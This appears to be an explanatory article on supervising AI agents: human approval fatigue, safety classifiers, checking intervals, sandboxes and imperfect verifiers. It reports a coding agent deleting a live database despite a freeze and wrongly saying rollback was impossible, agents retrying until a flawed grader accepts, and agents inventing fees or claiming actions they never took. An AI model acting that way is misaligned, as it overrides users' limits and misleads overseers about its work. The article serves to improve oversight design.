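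In the example of the €200 payment, if the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, the threshold for asking rises from 1% to about 7%. Asking about the supplier with new bank details, where the risk is 5%, would then no longer be worth the cost.

Fatigue can explain the decline from 17% to 5%, but not why the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands early on. They may have been less careful than usual because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. The request may also have been hard to understand, or the testers may have trusted the agent from the start.

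Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier examines each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result, and it reports no false-alarm rate for the test.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

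### Would fewer questions help?

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask less often and choose the questions better. Turan simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then gets steadily worse until they catch only 20%. When the agent asks about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when it asks about only the riskiest 64%. The simulation assumes that people tire in this way, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

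Yan tested the idea on 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, the assistant asked for approval before every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. In the third group, participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each.

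| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The screening model chose well, referring all seven unrequested actions to the participants and only three of the 11 requested ones. Even so, these participants blocked no more than those who had to review every action. An 18-action session may be too short to cause fatigue, so fewer questions could still help over a full working day. But the result suggests that people also approve unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue. For example, the assistant's offer to call the airport and confirm the flight looked helpful, and 88% of those who reviewed every action allowed it.

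People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Part of the difference arises because those who chose "never" weren't asked, but the approval rate was still 58% when these automatic blocks were counted as refusals. Setting the rules may have made participants feel protected, but the study compared whole designs, so it can't show the cause.

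Learning rules from a user's past approvals has a similar weakness. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A harness that stops asking after ten approvals could therefore permanently allow actions that the user approved only out of fatigue.

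### What the request shows

A request for approval doesn't always reveal an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the user approved a request that didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

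Context can also make an otherwise harmless action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, if an agent has copied customer records into a folder, a later request to share that folder with a contractor looks harmless to someone who has forgotten the copying.

One remedy is to show an action's effect, such as the lines an edit would change. Another is to ask for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, finds that plans and previews of edits give users the most information, while most requests in current products show only a raw one-line command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently pay attention to plans, but the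 figure doesn't show how many errors they catch, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so some actions still need separate approval. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four coding sessions at once and checking on them only when necessary. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on Kai's behalf, Kai goes back to approving each item. Kai is therefore asked when a mistake would affect other people, and the agent doesn't have to predict its own errors.

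## When and how often should an agent check?

An agent that checks only at the end of a task may find that it has built forty steps of work on an early mistake. If it checks after every step, it finds mistakes immediately, but the checks may take more work than they save. The best interval is between these extremes and can be calculated.

### A formula for the interval

Suppose an agent checks its work every $k$ steps. Each check costs $C$, each step goes wrong with probability $q$, and after an error every further step before the next check wastes $w$. The checks cost $C/k$ per step. An error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average it lasts about $k/2$ steps and wastes $wk/2$. The total cost per step is therefore about

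$$\frac{C}{k} + \frac{qwk}{2}.$$

The first term falls as $k$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{qw}}.$$

For example, measure work in steps, so that $w = 1$. If a check takes as much work as two steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the agent should check every 20 steps. Checks then add 0.1 steps of work per step, and errors add another 0.1. Checking twice or half as often raises the total only from 0.2 to 0.25, so a rough estimate of $q$ is good enough. Checking after every step would add about 2, ten times as much as checking every 20 steps.

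Checks that take more effort should be less frequent. For the same agent, a program that takes as much effort as 0.02 steps should run every two steps, while a person whose review takes as much effort as 50 steps should check every 100. If the program catches three quarters of the errors, the person has a quarter as many left to find and should check every 200 steps.

The formula assumes that errors are rare enough that an interval seldom contains two, that the agent can repair the damage once it finds an error, and that $C$ is fixed. If part of $C$ grows with the number of steps under review, that part adds the same amount per step at any interval, so only the fixed part, such as the interruption, belongs in the formula.

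### When the check misses errors

Many verifiers miss most errors. Let $r$ be the catch rate, and suppose for now that every check has the same independent chance $r$ of catching an error. The error lasts about $k/2$ steps until the first check. On average it then gets past $1/r - 1$ checks, each of which adds $k$ steps. Its expected duration is $k(1/r - 1/2)$, and the best interval becomes

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{qw\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}.$$

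With a catch rate of 20%, the agent in the example should check about every 7 steps instead of every 20. The total cost triples to 0.6 per step, and an error still lasts about 30 steps on average.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much repeated, independent checks of a single result help. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong results and 90% of right ones, and the agent keeps a result only if every check accepts it. Each check then cuts the odds that an accepted result is wrong to a third of what they were. If 10% of results start out wrong, only 0.4% of those that pass three checks are wrong. The three checks also reject 27% of the right results, which the agent has to produce again.

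Repetition doesn't help if the verifier misses the same errors each time. A verifier that misreads a request, for example, will accept a total of the wrong column however often it checks. Suppose it always catches one fifth of the errors and never catches the rest. Its catch rate is again 20%, but the checks now affect only a fifth of the errors, so the best interval is $\sqrt{2C/(rqw)}$, or about 45 steps. The other errors last until the end of the task whatever the interval. A designer therefore can't decide between checking every 7 steps and every 45 from the catch rate alone. Running the verifier again on errors it has missed would help the designer decide. If it misses them again, the money is better spent on a different kind of check.

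### Young's checkpoint formula

Operators of early computers had almost the same problem. A long computation that crashed had to start again unless the machine had saved its progress at a checkpoint. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the least time is lost when the interval between saves is about

$$T_c = \sqrt{2T_sT_f},$$

where $T_s$ is the time a save takes and $T_f$ is the average time between failures. His example was an IBM 360/50 that ran for just under 15 hours between failures and needed 15 seconds to save. It should have saved every 21 minutes.

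This is the checking formula with $T_s$ in place of $C$, $T_f$ in place of $1/q$, and $w = 1$. In both problems, each failure wastes half an interval of work on average. Young assumes that the operator notices a crash at once, and that the crash destroys the work done since the last save. An agent's unnoticed mistake leaves the earlier work intact but spoils the work done between the mistake and the next check.

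*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that engineers still use Young's formula. The paper counts only the part of a save that delays the computation. Checks can also run in the background. *interwhen* (2026), a system for steering reasoning models, runs its verifiers while the model keeps reasoning, because checking only the final answer and retrying after an error takes too long.

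Sometimes an agent learns only that something in the last $k$ steps is wrong. If it returns to the last accepted point and redoes all $k$ steps, an error wastes a whole interval instead of half. Zhao and colleagues show that the factor of 2 then disappears, and the best interval is about $\sqrt{C/q}$, or 14 steps in the example.

They tested their version on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous result. The model got about 5% of steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. From separate data, the researchers predicted that checking every 4 steps would be the most efficient way to reach 90% success. This schedule was the most efficient on 100 new chains, with one failure and the equivalent of 25.2 model calls, exactly as predicted. However, the check was a program that could compute the right answer itself, and an agent rarely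 has such a program.

### Where to put the checks

Checks should be unevenly spaced when steps differ in risk. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that calculates when a person should review an agent's plan. It works backward from the last step. For each possible next check, it adds the review time to the expected time for finding an error and redoing the work that followed. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the last two 85%. After confirming step 1, the person should check again after step 2, but after confirming step 3 they can wait until step 5.

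In a study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at points chosen by a program reduced the average time per task to 229 seconds, from 265 seconds with one check at the end. These checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review. The comparison used only tasks that contained an error, so the checks would save less time with an agent that usually succeeds.

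More frequent checks may matter less than better ones. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested a model judge that reviewed a web agent either when it tried to stop or every five steps. On the benchmark VisualWebArena, the more frequent reviews raised the success rate from 46.1% to 46.9%. Improving the judge with a two-step prompt, while still reviewing only at the end, raised the rate to 54.0%. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the gains were closer, at 0.9 points for more frequent reviews and 1.5 for the better judge.

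### Paying to observe

A fixed schedule for checking doesn't depend on what the agent already knows. An agent learns little by checking after a predictable step, but it may learn a lot by checking after it sends an order over a bad connection. Several formal models therefore let the agent decide at every step whether to observe, with a penalty for each observation.

In the active-measure model of Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, the agent chooses a pair $(a_t, m_t)$. The action $a_t$ changes the environment, and $m_t$ determines whether the agent measures the result. A measurement costs $c$ and returns the new state. Without one, the agent estimates the state from its past experience. The agent tries to maximize

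$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t) - C(m_t)\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C(m_t)$ is $c$ if the agent measures and 0 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. If every measurement shows the whole state without error, the model is an action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process (ACNO-MDP).

Finding the best policy is difficult because every choice to look affects later choices. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, simplify the problem by separating the two decisions. Let $b(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the long-run value of action $a$ in that state for an agent that can always see the state for free. The agent first picks the action with the highest average value,

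$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

as if it would learn the true state right afterward. It then decides whether to look. Without discounting, and in slightly simplified form, the value of looking is

$$-c + \sum_{s'} b'(s')\left[\max_{a} Q(s',a) - Q(s',a_b)\right].$$

Here $b'$ is the agent's belief about the state after its action, and $a_b$ is the action it would take next without looking. The bracketed term is the loss from choosing $a_b$ when the state is $s'$. The agent looks if the result is at least zero.

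Uncertainty is a reason to check only if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose an agent has sent an order and believes there is an 80% chance that it arrived. The agent should move on if the order arrived and resend it if not. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Without checking, the agent moves on and expects 0.8. If checking reduces the payoff by $c$, the agent gets $1 - c$ by checking, so it should check when $c$ is less than 0.2. If the order carries an idempotency key, resending is right in both cases, so checking is worth nothing even though the agent is just as uncertain.

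Krale and colleagues prove that their method falls short of the best possible policy by at most the cost of measuring at every step. It does at least as well as an agent that measures at every step and acts on full information. The method loses reward when a slightly less rewarding action would have had a predictable result and needed no measurement. For example, it might pick a supplier who is one cent cheaper but whose deliveries all need checking.

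They tested the method on a small problem in which an action leads to a good state 80% of the time and to a bad one otherwise. Measuring is worthwhile there if it costs no more than 0.16. At a cost of 0.05, their basic algorithm averaged a return of 0.94 after costs, while Bellinger and colleagues' algorithm, AMRL-Q, never measured and averaged 0.82. They also used a game about crossing a frozen lake. In a version where half the moves carried the player two squares instead of one, their algorithm scored 0.75 and AMRL-Q scored 0.41. When every move was predictable, both scored the maximum of 1 without measuring. When players often slid sideways, neither scored well.

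AMRL-Q stopped measuring because of how it learns. After each step, it updates its estimates for acting with and without a measurement using the same reward and next state, but subtracts the measurement penalty only from the first. Measuring therefore always ends up with the lower estimate, since the benefit of the better decisions it allows is never included. A training method that penalizes checks without crediting their benefit can teach an agent to stop checking. Bellinger and colleagues presented AMRL-Q's shift away from measurement as a strength, which it is in a predictable environment.

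Learned schedules can also be sensible. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021), an agent landing a simulated spacecraft measured at every step early on, at every other step in the middle, and not at all close to the ground. It made nearly half as many measurements as usual. An agent balancing a pole measured at every other step whether the penalty per measurement was 0.1 or 0.3. Between measurements, it saw only the last one, and agents with a memory of earlier steps could skip more than half of the measurements.

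### When the reward stays hidden

In these models, the agent always receives its reward, even when it chooses not to observe the state. In the monitored decision processes of Kazemipour and colleagues, the monitor can hide the reward. Each of the agent's actions has one part that affects the environment and another, such as asking for a rating, that affects the monitor.

Suppose a support agent can send a standard reply, which is worth 1, or a personal one, which is worth either 0 or 3 to this company's customers, with both values equally likely at first. Without feedback, the agent should send the personal reply, for an average of 1.5. If it knew the personal reply's value, it could choose the better reply each time, for an average of 2. A rating that reveals this value is therefore worth 0.5 for a single reply, but up to 50 over a hundred replies, because what the agent learns applies to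 all of them. An observation of the state, by contrast, loses its value when the state changes. It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask for ratings early and to observe the state throughout.

If the monitor never shows the value of a personal reply, the agent can't learn it. Whatever the agent does, it observes the same things whether the value is 0 or 3, so any policy behaves the same way in both cases. Suppose the standard reply is worth 1 and the agent sends the personal reply with probability $x$. Compared with the best choice, it loses $x$ per reply if the personal reply is worth 0 and $2(1-x)$ if it is worth 3. The larger of these losses is smallest at $x = 2/3$, where both are 2/3, and more experience can't reduce this worst-case loss. The cautious algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues, which assumes the worst about rewards that stay hidden, would always send the standard reply.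 This guarantees a value of 1 but loses 2 per reply if customers prefer the personal one. Only outside knowledge or a change to the monitor can improve on these policies.

### Late feedback

If the result of a check arrives $d$ steps late, every error wastes another $wd$. In the first example, a delay of five steps raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.25 per step. The best interval is still 20 steps, because the delay adds the same loss per error whatever the interval. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves the corresponding result for computers with randomly timed errors, and corrects an earlier paper that had lengthened the interval to allow for the delay.

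Delay does more harm when an agent keeps adjusting the same quantity. For example, a shop might have 40 surplus crates and an agent that each day removes half the surplus shown in the latest count. If the count is current, the surplus halves every day. If the count is five days old, it still shows a surplus of 40 for the first six days, so the agent removes 20 crates on each of them. It removes another 10 on the seventh day, which leaves the shop 90 crates short. The agent then adds too many crates, and the swings keep growing.

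Let $x(t)$ be the surplus on day $t$, $g$ the fraction the agent corrects, and $d$ the delay in days:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - g\,x(t-d).$$

To find out when the swings die away, try a solution of the form $x(t) = z^t$, which gives $z^{d+1} - z^d + g = 0$. The surplus shrinks if every solution $z$ has a size below 1. At the boundary, $z = e^{i\theta}$, and the equation then requires $g = 2\sin(\theta/2)$, with the smallest possible angle being $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$. The correction therefore has to satisfy

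$$0 < g < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right).$$

A stricter limit, $g \le d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$, ensures that a steady surplus shrinks without ever turning into a shortage.

| Delay in steps | Largest stable correction | Largest correction without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

With current counts, the agent can remove the whole surplus in one day, but with counts five days old, it can remove only about 7% per day without causing a shortage. Late feedback therefore slows the agent's corrections even after the information arrives.

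An agent can avoid such small corrections by making one full correction and waiting until the count reflects it. It can also subtract from the count the crates it has removed since then, but this works only if its record of its own actions is accurate. The exact limits apply to a single number with a fixed delay, but a similar problem arises when an agent pays a bill, reads an outdated list of transactions and pays again.

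### Actions that can't be undone

The interval formula assumes that a later check can still limit the damage. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, finding the error one step later is no better than finding it twenty steps later. The agent has to check such actions before taking them.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

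The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's tools still allowed it to delete the data. If the agent had worked on a separate database, the same command would have destroyed only test records. Its claim about the rollback was a guess. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes it can undo a deletion may go ahead with it.

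An undo is reliable only if someone has tested it, for instance by restoring a backup to a separate machine and comparing the records. A copy from before the error must also still exist. Aupy and colleagues show that when a system keeps a limited number of copies, an error may go unnoticed until all of them contain it. Suppose a company makes hourly backups, keeps the last five, and takes two hours on average to notice a corrupted record. If these delays follow an exponential distribution, the chance that no clean copy is left can be as high as 13.5%. Their model avoids this by verifying the data immediately before saving it, so that the newest copy is always good. This works only if the verification catches every error.

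Other measures reduce risk before an action takes effect. In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. If an agent wants to delete inactive accounts and the dry run lists 12,000 instead of the expected 12, the agent can stop. But the data may change between the dry run and the real run. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a staged commit, in which the system holds the exact proposed changes until a person or program releases them.

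A sandbox lets the agent carry out the action in an isolated copy of the environment, but the copy may leave out what matters. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, acknowledges that its sandboxes don't fully reproduce the permissions, shared users and long-running services of real systems. Limits on actions work even when nobody can predict an action's effects. If an agent can pay at most €200 at a time and needs a review after every 20 payments, it can lose no more than €4,000 between reviews.

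### Trying each action on a copy

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, called a shield, that combines several of these ideas. The team tested it on simulated agents that plan medical evacuations. Before a tool call takes effect, the shield applies it to a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against rules about where patient records may go, who must have given permission, and what the reports contain. If the result breaks a rule, the shield discards it and returns the reason to the agent.

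The shield also takes earlier actions into account, so it can block a step that looks harmless by itself. In a set of 18 designed cases, a simpler program that checked each call separately missed two thirds of the violations and interfered with a third of the legitimate tasks. The full shield, on its strictest setting, made no errors.

In a larger test, a simple planning program without access to the rules attempted 400 missions. It broke a rule in 77% of them without the shield and in none with it. With the shield, it delivered the patient's record in 85% of missions, down from 100%. The shield blocked at least one call in 308 missions. The planner found a permitted alternative in 248 of these and stopped in the other 60, where no permitted destination was within reach. A check took about 5 microseconds on average.

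The violation rate of 77% was high because the planner did not know the rules, so it is not an estimate for language-model agents. In a small test with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, the shield prevented every violation in 24 runs, but it also refused several calls per run even when nobody was trying to mislead the agent. The shield's copy of the world was accurate because that world was itself a simulation. An agent that books real flights would have to try its actions on an estimate of the airline's records, which may no longer match them. The researchers also found that a shield protects only against actions that pass through it, so designers have to make sure that every tool call goes through the shield.

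### Checking only the actions that change something

Most of an agent's steps only gather information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the benchmark of the same name) proposes asking for confirmation only before actions that change something, such as a refund or a cancellation. In simulated airline and retail support, such actions made up 14% to 18% of steps.

The researchers counted how many more or fewer record-changing actions each run took than a reference solution. Each extra or missing action reduced the odds of success by 87% to 96% in the airline tasks and by 55% to 92% in the retail tasks, depending on the model. An extra or missing lookup reduced the odds by only 1% to 19%. This difference arises partly because the benchmark grades runs by comparing the final records with the correct ones, and an unnecessary search doesn't change any records.

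In the SABER safeguard, a second model detects when the agent is about to change something. It reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also summarizes older parts of the conversation. The researchers corrected errors in the benchmark and then ran three models with and without the safeguard:

| Model | Airline, without → with | Retail, without → with |
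|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

For Qwen3 on the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 percentage points, and together they added about 20. On the retail tasks, either one alone did better than the two together.

The confirmations came from a language model playing the customer, which had a description of what the customer wanted and was not subject to fatigue. Real users may help much less, since Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. But asking about one step in six at least gives them fewer requests to read.

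### Cost, delay and reliability

The table collects measurements of different kinds of checks. The checks can't be ranked from these measurements, which come from different tasks and are counts of different things.

| Check | Cost | Delay | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking a math answer (DeepSeek-R1) | About 3,100 extra tokens | Half a minute at 100 tokens a second | Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.6% |
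| Read-back after an unclear reply | An extra call | Usually short, longer if the service returns old values | Runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% |
| Recalculating a spreadsheet, with a small trained verifier | About a tenth of a large model's call, by the company's estimate | Not measured | Caught 20% of wrong workbooks, with no false alarms on 357 correct ones |
| Structural analysis and building-code check | Two to three times the computing | About two minutes for a whole design | Compliant designs rose from 56.8% to 98.6% |
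| Word-counting classifier | Almost nothing, once trained on labeled runs | 1 millisecond | AUROC of about 83% for false success |
| Model judge reading a transcript | A model call | 4 seconds | AUROC of 65% at most for false success |
| Microsoft's Universal Verifier, with screenshots | Several model calls | After the run | Caught 92% of failed runs, but rejected 31% of successful ones |
| Human approval of each action | An interruption every time | Seconds, or hours if the person is away | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
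| Anthropic's classifier before each action | A check on every action | Not reported | Blocked 89% of the same commands, false alarms not reported |
| Trial on a copy (Kekatos and colleagues) | Building the copy and writing the rules | About 5 microseconds | No violations in 400 simulated missions, but 15% ended without a delivery |

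## What happens when the feedback is wrong or becomes the target?

An agent that checks at the right moments can still do damage if the check is wrong. Suppose a shop wants to keep 100 crates in stock, and its ordering agent reads a daily count from a sensor that misses 20 crates in one corner. The agent orders until the count reaches 100, and the shop ends up with 120. An agent that ignored the count and reordered whatever the shop sold would have kept the stock at 100 until theft or breakage reduced it.

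Let $x_t$ be the surplus on day $t$, $\beta$ the constant error of the count (here −20), $v_t$ a random error that averages zero, and $g$ the fraction of the apparent surplus that the agent corrects each day:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - g(x_t + \beta + v_t).$$

On average the surplus settles at $-\beta$, or 20 crates, and $g$ affects only how quickly it gets there. Random error that is typically of size $\sigma$ and independent from day to day makes the stock fluctuate by about $\sigma\sqrt{g/(2-g)}$. If the count is typically off by 6 crates, the stock fluctuates by about 6 crates when the agent corrects the whole difference, and by about 2 when it corrects a fifth of it. Smaller corrections or repeated counts therefore reduce the noise, but removing the error from the missing corner requires a different sensor.

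Tests can also fail to check what a change is meant to improve. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. For most of the fixes that maintainers merged, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of a speedup. Running a new test on the old code first, where it should fail, would expose this problem.

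An accurate signal can also become misleading because of the agent's own effort. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a report and submits the one that a judge scores highest. Each score is the version's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average about zero across all 100 versions, but the winner probably scored highest partly because of a positive error. On average, its score is 3.5 points above the mean, while its true quality is only 1.8 points above the mean.

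Rare flaws in a grader do more harm when an agent submits the best of many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 hits a flaw that earns full marks, an agent that submits its first attempt will rarely benefit, but an agent that makes 1,000 attempts and submits the top scorer has a 63% chance of finding the flaw. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

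### Retrying until the verifier accepts

The simplest way for an agent to aim at a check is to keep trying until it passes. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that are right, and suppose the verifier accepts all of these and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted result is right is then

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)f}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, 1,000 attempts produce 200 right results, all accepted, and 800 wrong ones, of which 80 are accepted. So 200 of the 280 accepted results, or 71%, are right. More retries don't change this share, only how often the agent ends up with something to submit.

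| Attempts allowed | Right result submitted | Wrong result submitted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 71.3% | 28.5% | 0.1% |

Here, retrying raises the share of tasks done correctly from 20% to 71%, but it also raises the share of tasks where someone receives a wrong result as finished work from 8% to 28.5%. To make accepted work right 95% of the time, the designer would have to lower $f$ to about 1.3%. Doubling the agent's accuracy to 40% without changing $f$ would make accepted work right only 87% of the time.

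Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check whether solutions were correct. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

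The researchers then assigned a penalty to each wrong solution that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a right solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even when computing was free. At higher penalties, it was sometimes zero. At low penalties, it was much higher for some models. These models are old, but the reason for stopping early doesn't depend on their age.

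The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent gets 80% of attempts right on the easy tasks and 1% on the hard ones, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts on both. Of the results that pass on the first attempt, 87% are right. By the tenth attempt, the agent has finished nearly all the easy tasks, and only 9% of the results that pass on that attempt are right. If a wrong result does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after one attempt.

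### Newer evidence on imperfect verifiers

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to tasks of unequal difficulty and to verifiers that make correlated mistakes. One of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With up to 10,000 attempts, a right answer turns up for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer is right for only about 43%. More attempts don't help at that point, because the agent's problem is recognizing which of its answers is right.

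Iyengar also found that fixed tests accept a larger share of a better model's mistakes. Across 17 models on the same kind of programming problem, this share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes tend to be more subtle. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted solutions are wrong more often, because weaker models produce many more wrong solutions. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass, 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong. The figure is only 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time, even if 31% of its wrong solutions pass.

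A catch rate measured on last year's agent may therefore overstate how many of this year's agent's errors the verifier catches. The verifier's owner can compensate by raising the passing mark, but only if the verifier gives a score rather than just a pass or fail. In tests with 19 verifiers that give scores, setting the mark separately for each model removed the stronger model's advantage in getting wrong answers accepted.

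Repeated verification has its own limit, because judges share errors. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of math problems convinced at least six of eight model judges. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judge calls accepts. With many attempts on one task, going from one call to $k$ makes accepted answers less reliable if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

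On the math problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, and the share of tasks solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of tasks solved by up to 4.8 points.

How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts the agent gets. With a single attempt, a software repair agent resolved 32.5% of issues. When a model judge filtered its patches at a threshold of 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold became worthwhile. Iyengar's method chooses the number of attempts, the models and the threshold from a small sample of labeled runs. On new tasks, its best versions came within 0.7 points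 of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### Code that passes its tests

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They objected to poor style, to changes that broke other code, and sometimes to patches that didn't fix the reported problem.

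Human review is also a noisy signal. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged, and METR's estimate allows for this. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the reviewers. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do considerably better.

Experts reject fewer patches that pass the tests when they check only whether the repair is complete. *SecProbe* (2026) tests coding agents on repairing security vulnerabilities. An expert examined 100 patches that had passed the tests and judged 8 incomplete. The expert looked only for gaps in the repair, whereas METR's maintainers could also reject a working patch because they disliked the code.

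The tests themselves may reject correct work or accept incomplete work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. Engineers chose this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review with a final human judgment put it at 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Requiring unstated details can be as harmful as testing too little, because an agent that revises its code until the tests pass may spoil a correct solution.

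### The right result by the wrong procedure

Suppose an agent correctly cancels a flight at a customer's request, but first tells the customer about a fee that doesn't exist. The final records are correct, so the run passes a check of the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a corrupt success. In a false success, by contrast, the records are wrong.

The study ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. A run counted as a proper success only if the agent also followed company policy, described that policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data faithfully, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

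| Model | Retail: all successes → proper ones | Airline: all successes → proper ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Mistral did better than Kimi in retail when judged by final records, but Kimi had more proper successes. Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds, while Kimi mostly misstated or broke policies. GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had already confirmed, then never did.

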